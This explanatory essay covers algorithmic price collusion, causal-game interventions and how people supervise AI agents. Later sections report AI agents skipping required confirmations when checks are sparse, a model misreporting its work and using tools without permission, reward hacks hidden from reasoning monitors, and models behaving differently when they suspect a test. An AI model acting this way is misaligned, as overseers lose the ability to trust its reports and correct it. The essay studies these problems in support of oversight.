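Many online sellers let software find the best price by experiment, and the software usually ignores competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated what happens when two competing sellers do this. Their algorithm gives each price a score:

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has tried the price. The second term favors prices with few trials. Each period, the algorithm charges the price with the highest score.

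Suppose the two sellers above can charge only $3 or $5. A seller's profits are

| | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $3 | 21 | 27 |
| Seller charges $5 | 15 | 25 |

Charging $3 earns more whatever the rival charges. Each algorithm begins by trying both prices once. If both sellers try the prices in the same order, each records a profit of 21 for $3 and 25 for $5, and favors $5. If they try them in opposite orders, each records 27 for $3 and 15 for $5, and favors $3. But their records are identical, so from the third period on they always change prices together. The average for $3 falls toward 21 and the average for $5 rises toward 25, until both sellers charge $5 almost all the time. Hansen and colleagues proved this for any two prices with this pattern of profits, as long as demand has no random variation.

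Random variation can break the pattern, because it gives the two sellers different records. In simulations with 91 possible prices, the competitive price was $0.40 and the best joint price was $0.80. When random shocks changed profits by up to $10 either way, the median price was $0.47, statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price. When the shocks were at most $0.10, the median was $0.75. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the simulations with large shocks and 69% of those with small ones.

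The sellers end up with high prices because they misjudge demand. In the two-seller example, a seller who alone raises its price by a dollar loses two sales. If the rival's price always rises at the same time, the seller loses only one and concludes that customers care little about price. Hansen, Misra and Pai's online appendix (2020) shows that perfectly correlated prices lead to the joint monopoly price, $5 in this example, while uncorrelated prices lead to $3.33.

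Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, cover the cases in between. Let A be the amount by which the rival's test price tends to rise for each dollar by which the seller's own test price rises. A seller who can't see the rival's price estimates that a dollar's increase costs 2 − A sales. If both sellers do this, they settle at

p = 10/(3 − A)

When A = 0.5, the price is $4. Each seller acts as if it believed the other would match half of any price increase, although neither reasons about the other.

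Sellers' tests can coincide without any agreement. Light and Wang mention that Amazon limits how often software can request data, which encourages sellers to update prices in batches at the same hours. Many also use the same pricing services, and events such as Black Friday move everyone's prices at once. Correlated tests can also lead to prices below the competitive level, rather than above it, if small sellers can see a major seller's price but not each other's.

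Choosing test prices at random solves the problem only if the rival's prices don't move with them. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, two sellers who each independently picked a random price 1% of the time ended up at $0.41 or $0.42. But if a seller sets its price by flipping a coin and the rival copies the result, heads still raises both prices. The seller's price no longer depends on the season or the weather, but the seller still finds that it loses only one sale when it raises its price by a dollar. The same happens if both sellers use a pricing service that flips one coin for all its clients.

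These two cases produce the same data but call for different decisions. A rival that copies test prices will presumably copy a lasting increase too, so the estimate correctly predicts what the seller will earn at $5. A rival whose test prices are merely set by the same coin flips will keep its own price when the seller changes its regular price, and the seller will earn much less than expected. Including the rival's price in the estimate corrects this error, and in Light and Wang's model it leads all sellers back to the competitive price. But it would also hide the benefit of raising the price when the rival does copy.

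Independent tests at the start may not be enough if the sellers then stop experimenting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who begin with independent random prices and then charge whatever looks best given all their past data. If both start low, both raise their prices over the same period, and each sees its sales hold up better than expected. If the initial prices vary very little and enough time passes, two sellers who start around $2 in our example end up at $5, while two who start around $4 stay there. Light and Wang's sellers avoid this because they keep experimenting and use only the latest batch of data.

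Hansen and colleagues also looked at prices for 830 products on Amazon. The top two sellers' prices tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. For products where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the number of new reviews, these prices were more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but they couldn't see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and changes in a shared supplier's prices could produce similar correlations.

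### High prices backed by punishment

The best-known simulations of this kind gave sellers more information by letting them see each other's past prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020) that these sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The sellers' algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates the current and later profits from each action in each situation. They learned to reward a rival's high prices and punish low ones.

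In the two-seller example, the threat of punishment can support a price of $5. A seller who undercuts the rival by charging $3.75 earns $28.13 that day, $3.13 more than at $5. If the rival then charges $3.33 for a while, both earn $22.22 a day, $2.78 less than at $5. One day of this punishment is too short to deter undercutting. Two days are enough if the seller values each day at more than about 67% of the day before, and if the punishment never ends, the threshold falls to about 53%. As with the central bank's reputation, the response comes after the act, so an act-level calculation that looks far enough ahead includes it.

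Baek and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on settings such as how patient the algorithms are and how often they experiment. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite research suggesting that the algorithms collude because they explore too little, and that forcing them to explore more lowers prices. High prices may not require punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a seller who commits to an algorithm that earns about as much over time as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. According to Baek and colleagues, prices still end up above the competitive level if the rival roughly optimizes against that algorithm.

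The best field evidence comes from German gas stations, which began to adopt pricing software around 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the interaction between the algorithms matters, but the rise could reflect punishment, correlated experiments or something else.

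### Language models that set prices

Sellers can now ask a language model to set their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish and colleagues, 2024) found that such agents could reach high prices without anyone telling them to collude.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) put the agents in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that chose a price every period, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices well above that. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, ended up near the competitive price.

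To find the reason, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with less extreme competition. Whether the agent named a single price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowered prices much more. Each variant had only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. When they had full histories and could see rival prices, the agents discussed the rival's behavior in 96% to 99% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% when they had neither. Agents with full histories often reasoned that undercutting the rival could lead it to lower its prices later, and they sometimes rejected a price that would have been profitable against the rival's current one. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not show how a model reaches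 its decision.

One run shows how quickly an agent can use a rival's response. The rival followed a fixed rule of raising its price one step after a sale and lowering it one step otherwise. From the third period on, the language model matched the rival's price. The two then split the customers, which counted as a sale, so the rival kept raising its price and the model kept matching it. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

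Expecting a rival to cooperate can also be expensive. One model with full histories faced an algorithm that used the visible prices to work out what every alternative would have earned. The model kept its price high for about 200 periods while the algorithm stayed one or two steps below, and the algorithm took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. Differences in patience could cause similar trouble, according to the economic model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). In the two-seller example, a seller who values tomorrow's profit at 40% of today's would undercut a price of $5 even if the punishment lasted forever.

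Bichler and colleagues also measured how much more their agents could have earned by charging the best fixed price, given what the rival actually charged. They note that this doesn't show what the agents would have earned if the rival had reacted to that price. Because this is an act-level measure, an agent can score low on it, meaning it had little to gain, and still have a poor policy.

### Before or after the rival chooses

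Evaluating a price change requires deciding whether the rival knows about it when choosing its own rule. Hammond and colleagues make this explicit in a *causal game*, a causal diagram in which some nodes are players' decisions and others are their payoffs. They call an intervention *post-policy* if it comes after the players have settled on their policies, and *pre-policy* if it comes before, so the others can adapt.

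The mechanized graph of the two-seller example has the same two layers as the one for the crossing, but arrows run both ways between the sellers' pricing rules because each seller's choice of rule depends on the other's. A post-policy intervention cuts the arrow from one seller's rule to its price and leaves both rules unchanged, so the rival's price stays at $3.33. A pre-policy intervention sets the seller's rule and cuts only the arrow into it from the rival's rule. The arrow to the rival's rule remains, so the rival chooses again.

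The pre-policy answer is correct only if what the rival wants and how it chooses stay the same. Hammond and colleagues represent how a player chooses by a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules the player might adopt in each situation. A rival that picks its most profitable price has a different relation from one that always matches the first seller's price. Both charge $3.33 as long as the first seller does, so the first seller couldn't tell which rival it faces from years of data at that price. If it charged $5, it would earn $18.75 against the profit-maximizing rival and $25 against the matching one.

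The difference in timing can also reverse an answer in Hammond and colleagues' own example, the job market in which a firm sees workers' education but not whether they are hard-working. Suppose the government closes the universities. With their payoffs, which include a loss of 1 to the firm for rejecting a hard worker, the worker's average outcome is as follows:

| Equilibrium before the closure | Before | Universities close, firm keeps its hiring rule | Universities close, firm adapts |
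|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers attend | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Everybody attends | 3.5 | between 0 and 3 | 5 |

If everyone used to attend college, the firm had little reason to hire people without a degree. If the college closes after the firm has fixed its hiring rule, many workers are left without a job. If the firm knows about the closure before it sets the rule, it hires everyone, since the lack of a degree no longer indicates anything, and workers save the cost of studying.

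Often only some players know about a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to such cases by letting each player respond only to the interventions that player can see. It also proves that any intervention is a combination of four basic ones: fixing a variable such as a price, fixing a mechanism such as a pricing rule, adding a variable, and removing one.

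In a market with three sellers, each sells 10 − 2p units plus half the sum of the other two prices, where p is its own price. The competitive price is again $3.33. If one seller switches to $5 and neither rival knows in advance, that seller earns $16.67. If one rival knows and picks its most profitable price while the other stays at $3.33, the seller earns $17.19. If both rivals know and respond this way, it earns $17.86. Asking only whether "the market" has adapted would overlook the case where just one rival responds.

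### When there are several equilibria

The job market has three kinds of equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. This lets one check whether a statement is true in all of them. For example, closing the universities never makes workers worse off if the firm can adapt, whichever equilibrium the country started in. If the firm can't adapt, whether workers end up worse off depends on the starting equilibrium. One can also assign probabilities to the equilibria, but these have to come from outside the game.

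Predicting prices after a change is harder when several equilibria remain. In the repeated two-seller game, patient sellers can sustain a price of $5 by threatening to punish undercutting, but they can also charge $3.33 forever. Suppose a regulator caps prices at $3.33 for a year and then lifts the cap. The sellers' aims and demand are the same as before, but the equilibrium calculation doesn't determine which price they will charge next.

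Bichler and colleagues make the same point about repeated games in general. The theory describes which prices sellers can sustain, but it doesn't predict which they will reach, because that depends on how they learn. To make a single forecast, an economist would have to model the learning process and assume that it stays the same when the policy changes.

### Learning that anticipates a rival's learning

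An algorithm can be designed to take a rival's learning into account. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a well-known method for this, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018).

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff while the other player's policy stays fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of this ordinary kind, and considers how its own policy will affect that step. Let V₁ be its own payoff, V₂ the rival's, and η the size of the rival's step. For the two sellers, LOLA adjusts the price p in proportion to

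∂V₁/∂p + η × (∂V₁/∂p′) × (∂²V₂/∂p∂p′)

The first term is the ordinary one. In the second, ∂²V₂/∂p∂p′ measures how a higher price gives the rival more reason to raise its own, and ∂V₁/∂p′ measures how much the seller would gain if it did. With the demand above, the expression becomes

(10 − 4p + p′) + ηp

When both sellers charge $3.33, the ordinary term is zero, so ordinary learners keep that price. With η = 0.5, the second term is 1.67, so a LOLA learner raises its price. If both sellers use LOLA with this η, they settle at 10/(3 − η) = $4 and earn $24 each. The formula is the same as for correlated experiments, with η in place of A. In that case the sellers mistakenly acted as if the rival would follow, while LOLA is designed to account for the rival's response.

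A LOLA seller can lose profit by overestimating how much its rival will respond. Suppose it sets η = 0.5, which assumes that the rival will follow half of any price increase. Against an ordinary learner, it settles at $3.85 and the rival at $3.46. The LOLA seller then earns $22.19, slightly less than at the competitive price, while the rival earns $23.96. The ordinary learner eventually follows only a quarter of any increase, so the correct value is η = 0.25. With that value, the LOLA seller settles at $3.57, the best price to commit to against this rival.

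Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a policy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting. Two LOLA learners usually learned tit for tat, which means cooperating as long as the other player did so in the last round. (The twins in the earlier version of the game play only once, so they can't respond to each other in this way.)

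LOLA requires the rival's payoffs and learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues removed both limits in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). Their learner plays against a rival throughout the rival's learning process, repeats this with new rivals, and improves its policy by comparing total payoffs. It can therefore discover how a rival adapts without being given the equations, which makes the method a direct test of policy-level interventions. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted the approach to train language models to steer other models, toward cooperation in some games and exploitable behavior in others. Bichler and colleagues' agents had no such training, but those with full histories also considered how a price would affect the rival's later prices.

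### Predicting an unfamiliar agent

Training against thousands of fresh copies of a stranger's AI agent is impossible. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tried to predict such an agent's next decision from a few of its earlier games. In these games, two agents divided a sum of money or haggled over the price of an item, exchanging messages with each offer. The researchers predicted whether an agent would accept an offer and, if not, what it would propose.

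Their predictor learned from games between 13 leading language models. They tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. It could use up to 16 earlier games by each agent but could not see the agent's instructions or code. It combined the offers and messages with signals from inside a small language model that read the same conversation. With 16 earlier games per agent, these signals reduced the error in predicting offers in the money-dividing game by 14%. The complete predictor also did better than a large language model that read the earlier games and guessed.

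These predictions can include reactions within a game, such as how an agent answers a low offer. But the earlier games show only how the agent behaved toward the opponents it met. If a buyer used the predictions to adopt a much tougher policy, the seller's owner might notice the lower profits and rewrite the agent. The 16 games contain no information about how the owner would rewrite it, so they are more useful for choosing the next offer than for setting policy over the next thousand sales.

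Agents could avoid some of this guesswork by reading each other's source code. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the two-seller example, each seller could submit a program that charges $5 if the other program is identical and $3.33 if it isn't. Both would earn $25, and neither could gain by submitting a different program, because its rival would then charge $3.33 and it would earn at most $22.22. The programs must match exactly, so even a change to a comment in one of them would bring both prices down.

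## AI agents and the people who supervise them

People who supervise an AI agent can often read records of everything it does, so they may notice a new habit sooner than a pedestrian or a rival seller would. In an invented example, a company's agent updates customer records and should ask for confirmation before it changes anything. Asking takes time, so the agent saves 1 unit per task if it doesn't ask. Reviewers check 10% of tasks, and the agent loses 5 units for each checked task in which it skipped the confirmation.

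Skipping the confirmation once gains an average of 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units. If the agent skips it every time, the reviewers notice and start checking 60% of tasks. Each skip then loses an average of 2 units (1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2). Skipping every time is worthwhile only if the reviewers end up checking fewer than 20% of tasks.

A short trial would wrongly suggest that the habit saves time. Suppose the reviewers need 20 tasks to notice it. The agent gains 10 units during those tasks, loses them over the next five and keeps losing after that, so a developer who stopped after 20 tasks would see only the gain.

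Companies also tend to run many copies of the same model, and a reviewer who catches one copy skipping a confirmation will probably check the others more often. One copy's choice to skip is close to a policy for all of them, so if 20 copies are running, reviewers have 20 skipped confirmations to notice after each copy has handled a single task.

The policy-level calculation favors asking only because the reviewers respond so strongly. If they were busy and raised their checks to just 15%, a habit of skipping would gain 0.25 units per task, and the calculation would favor it. Supervisors would presumably prefer an agent that asks because they told it to, regardless of what it expects them to notice.

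### How users adjust to an agent

Anthropic studied how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, the agent needs the user's approval for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

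Anthropic's explanation is that people stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to. So the kind of supervision changes as well as the amount. An analyst who counted only the sessions without full automatic approval would see their share fall from 80% to less than 60% and miss the increase in interruptions.

Some of the change may have little to do with trust. Anthropic points out that users may be adjusting the default settings to suit preferences they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, so comparing them with new users would overstate the effect of experience.

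The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at Anthropic's model releases that one would expect if users had responded immediately to what each new model could do. This fits users learning gradually from their own experience. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

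An agent can also ask for permission too often. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93% of permission requests. Too many requests can lead a user to stop reading them, even though each one looks like the safe choice because it takes a few seconds and gives the user another chance to catch a mistake. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, ten of which change or delete something, and two of those ten would do damage. If it asks about only those ten, the user reads every request and stops both mistakes. If it asks about all 100, the user gets tired of approving harmless actions, turns on automatic approval and stops neither. Anthropic's figures don't show how often this happens, but it would be the reverse of the error in the confirmation example, where the agent asks too little.

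### When a better model makes the team worse

Users also learn which of a model's answers to trust, and an update to the model can make that knowledge wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 for AI systems that advise people.

A program helps a doctor read 100 scans. It is right about all 80 clear scans and wrong about all 20 blurred ones. The doctor has learned to ignore it when a scan is blurred and gets 18 of those right without help, so together they read 98 of the 100 scans correctly.

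The developer then releases an update that is right about every blurred scan but wrong about 10 of the clear ones. The program's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%. But the doctor still accepts its answers on clear scans and ignores them on blurred ones, so together they now get only 70 + 18 = 88 scans right. After a while, the doctor learns to trust the program on blurred scans, which brings the total to 90. If the doctor also learns to spot the 10 clear scans that the program now gets wrong, and reads 9 of them correctly, the total reaches 99.

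| | Before the update | Right after it | Once the doctor has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Doctor and program | 98 | 88 | 90 to 99 |

Here the calculation that holds the doctor's habits fixed is correct at first but too pessimistic once the doctor adjusts. Which period matters more depends on how often the developer updates the program. If the doctor needs two months to adjust and a new version arrives every month, the doctor never catches up. Bansal and colleagues proposed training each new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. In the example, the developer would then give up some of the improvement on blurred scans if that were necessary to keep the program reliable on clear ones.

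### OpenAI's decision not to release a model

Supervisors can also respond before any user sees a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

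Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The agent in the confirmation example faces a similar trade-off. Pushing ahead helps it finish the task at hand, but a habit of pushing ahead contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release that model.

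OpenAI had already tightened its supervision that summer, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it expanded its monitoring and raised its alignment standards. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. By November, the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

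These measures also apply to models that had nothing to do with the incident. Calculating what one model gains or loses by its behavior would leave out the stricter treatment of later models.

A response function is hard to estimate from these events because the same test results might have led OpenAI to a different decision about Astra in a calmer month. OpenAI made the decision while much of the industry was calling for slower development, and announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

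### A penalty on written reasoning

So far, the agent has chosen a policy and its supervisors have responded. The roles reverse when supervisors choose a rule for training a model, because the model's behavior then depends on their rule.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of trouble such as *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

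During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. A supervisor who judged by the words would have thought hacking was disappearing. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the figures imply the following for every 100 hacks at the start:

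| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Even a careful supervisor who knew that the reasoning originally revealed 88.8% of hacks could have underestimated the total. Dividing the 80 hacks mentioned at the end by 0.888 gives an estimate of 90, but the true number was 126. The 88.8% was a reduced-form relation and held only under the training rule that produced it.

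Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average and a shortcut earns 1. If the grader checks only the solution, a shortcut earns the same whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so training doesn't push the model to change what it writes in its reasoning. Now suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and subtracts 0.7 points whenever it finds a shortcut there. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.3, less than an honest attempt, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so unmentioned shortcuts become more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the penalty or intend to hide anything.

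If the grader could detect shortcuts in the solution itself and subtracted 0.7 for them, both kinds of shortcut would earn 0.3 and the honest attempt would be the best option. In practice, graders miss some shortcuts, which is why supervisors want to read the reasoning.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, because the two runs used different training rules and each rule had time to take effect. Still, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

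Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping to that rule takes some discipline, because punishing a plan for a shortcut looks sensible to supervisors who have just read it. If they do this regularly, they will learn less from later plans. A central bank that has promised low inflation faces the same kind of temptation to break its commitment.

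The problem also affects comparisons between models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a comparison is sound if the detection method works equally well on old and new models. Examining the finished work is more likely to meet this condition than looking for confessions in the reasoning, because the developers may have changed how they train the reasoning between versions.

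### When models can tell that they are being tested

Supervisors also rely on tests, and a model may recognize them. OpenAI has published excerpts from the reasoning of an experimental model in hypothetical scenarios. In one, its instructions prohibited using code for a calculation. The model considered whether anyone could tell if it used code anyway, concluded that they could, and decided to obey. A model that reasons this way might behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

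Let a be the share of tests in which a model believes it is in a test, and b the share of real tasks in which it believes this. Let x be how often it misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and y how often it does so when it believes the task is real. Then

misbehavior in tests = ax + (1 − a)y

misbehavior in real use = bx + (1 − b)y

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the results could look like this:

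| | Believes it is a test (x) | Believes it is real (y) | Result in tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when tested | 1% | 6% | 2% | 5.5% |
| Behaves worse when tested | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

A model that recognizes a test may behave worse than it would in real use, although people usually worry about the opposite. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even though it had noted in its reasoning that the scenario was contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more frequent. Typically, Gemini treated the scenario as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

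The error is (a − b)(y − x), so it disappears if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use. Suppose a developer builds more realistic tests, and a falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the model learns in training that tests can look like ordinary work, it may become more suspicious of ordinary work, and b may rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The model in the first row then misbehaves 4.5% of the time in both tests and real use. The new tests are accurate, and they have also reduced real misbehavior from 5.5% to 4.5%, because the model now suspects a test more often in real use. An estimate that held the model's suspicions fixed would miss this reduction.

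Supervisors could try to estimate x and y separately by grouping test runs by whether the reasoning mentions a test. But the scenarios that look most artificial may also differ in other ways, such as offering a stronger temptation. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. If a developer penalized reasoning that mentions tests, the grouping would become less reliable, much as mentions of hacking became a less reliable sign of hacking in Google's run.

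The worry with tests of dangerous abilities is that a model might do badly on purpose and so look safer than it is. Google's report addresses both this possibility and a model's awareness of being tested in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Predicting behavior in a new setting

Even if a model never detects that it is being tested, its results may not show what it will do in situations that the tests left out. Suppose an agent asked for confirmation before every permanent deletion in 10,000 tests, and every file in those tests had a warning label. The agent may be asking because the deletion is permanent or because the file has a label, and the test results fit both explanations. In real use, 10% of the files have no label. An agent that responds to permanence will still ask every time, but one that responds only to the label will ask 90% of the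 time.

A few tests with unlabeled files would immediately narrow the range, which would stay at 90% to 100% even after another million tests with labeled files.

In 2025, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt derived limits of this kind for a broad class of agents. They assume that an agent has an internal model of how the world works and uses it to choose the action with the best predicted outcome. Observing the agent in known settings rules out some internal models but usually leaves several, just as the seller couldn't tell a price-matching rival from a profit-maximizing one. The remaining models may lead to different choices in a new setting. An observer can then predict the agent's behavior there only within a range, however much data from the known settings is available.

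Assuming that the agent pursues its aims consistently makes the task easier because it rules out erratic behavior. The range could be wider for a real system that sometimes acts inconsistently.

Whether a situation looks like a test can play the same role as the warning label. If every test looks like a test and no real task does, an agent with a perfect test record could still behave in any way in real use. The amount of supervision can play this role too. Suppose the agent in the confirmation example has always asked while reviewers were checking at least 10% of its tasks. The reviewers can't tell from its record whether it would still ask if they stopped checking. Users who switch to automatic approval after a long run of good behavior are guessing that their agent will keep behaving well unchecked.

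### One reply for everyone who might ask

Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which response policy would be best for the whole group.

The same model answers millions of people and treats similar messages similarly, so its reply to one person is a fairly good guide to what it tells everyone else who writes the same thing.

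Suppose 1,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Of these, 999 want to avoid an accident, and the answer is worth 1 unit to each of them. One wants to hurt somebody, and answering that person adds 500 units of harm. (The added harm would be much smaller if that person could read the same information on the bottle.) Answering everyone is worth 999 − 500 = 499 units, so answering is better than refusing. If the harm were 5,000 units, refusing would be better, even though nearly everyone who asks is harmless.

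But a model that thought only about the person in front of it could reach the same conclusions. With a 0.1% chance that the person is dangerous, an answer is worth 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 units, which is the same result divided by 1,000. Imagining the whole group may still help, because a model can easily round a small probability down to zero when only one person is asking. As long as the group stays the same, though, this only helps the model think more clearly about the odds, and the policy-level calculation adds nothing to the act-level one.

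The two differ when the policy changes who asks. Suppose word spreads that Claude answers this question, and dangerous people come to make up 4 of every 1,000 senders. Answering everyone then yields 996 − 2,000 = −1,004 units, so Claude should refuse. The exercise gives the right result only if the imagined senders are the people who would write to Claude once they knew how it replies.

People may also change what they write, as loan applicants changed how they used their phones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 senders truthfully say they are nurses, and the AI gives them fuller answers because of it. If this leads 50 people who aren't nurses to say they are, half of the claims will be false, and a rule that made sense for the original 50 may no longer make sense.

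Claude can't see such changes in a single conversation, because a message from a nurse looks the same as one from somebody pretending to be a nurse. Anthropic could compare misuse before and after a change in how Claude replies, but it would have to wait long enough for people to learn about the change and account for anything else that changed in the meantime.

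## Pearl, Heckman and the conditions for a sound policy evaluation

In most of the cases so far, an analyst could apply the do-operator correctly and still get the wrong answer, because the calculation held the modelers' behavior fixed. The fault could lie with the operator or with the model. The economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto think that the methods that Pearl, a computer scientist, built around the operator leave out much of what economists need. Pearl thinks the operator does what Haavelmo intended, and that analysts go wrong when they leave something out of the model or use it to answer the wrong question.

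### Thought experiments on equations

In Heckman and Pinto's account of Haavelmo, an economist first writes down equations that stay the same when someone changes their inputs. The effect of one input is what happens in a thought experiment where that input changes and the others don't. Whether any data could reveal this effect is a separate question.

Heckman and Pinto carry out the thought experiment by adding a variable. Suppose a seller charges more when its product is in fashion, so high prices and high sales often coincide. In the *hypothetical model*, the actual price still follows fashion, but the equation for sales uses a second price that varies independently of everything else. Comparing sales at different values of the second price gives the effect of price alone. Heckman and Pinto prove that if the second price replaces the first in every equation, the result is the same as the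 do-operator's. The second price can also replace the first in just one equation. For example, if shops give expensive products better shelf space, the economist can change what customers pay while the shops still react to the old price.

Their main complaint concerns the *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for working out from a causal diagram whether data can reveal an effect without an experiment. Economists often identify effects using assumptions that a diagram can't express. Suppose people who grew up near a college average half a year more schooling than others and earn $1,000 a year more. Assume that distance is unrelated to talent or family and affects pay only through schooling. If each extra year of schooling also raises everyone's pay by the same amount, that amount is 1,000/0.5 = $2,000 a year. The diagram can express the assumptions about distance but not the one about equal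 effects, so under the do-calculus the data can't determine the effect. Economists often replace the assumption of equal effects with a weaker one, that living nearer never leads anyone to get less schooling. The $2,000 is then the average effect for people whose schooling depends on distance.

Heckman and Pinto also point to loops in the diagram, which the do-calculus doesn't allow. The two sellers with no costs form a loop because each one's best price is (10 + p′)/4, where p′ is the other's price. They would put a hypothetical rival price into one seller's equation. If that price is $5, the seller charges $3.75.

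Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, distinguish four tasks: evaluating an existing policy, explaining how it works, forecasting what it would do elsewhere, and forecasting the effects of a policy nobody has tried. They say economists developed causal models for the last task, and they see Lucas's critique as an update of work Jacob Marschak published in 1953. In their view, the do-calculus handles only a limited class of such problems. Their *Econometric Causality* extends the criticism to a framework from statistics that starts from actual experiments instead of thought experiments.

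### Pearl's replies

Pearl (2013), in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"*, answers that their operation and his are logically equivalent, so any conclusion that can be drawn with one can be drawn with the other. He adds that Haavelmo wanted to simulate a government carrying out a policy, and that deleting an equation is closer to this than imagining an extra variable that varies at random.

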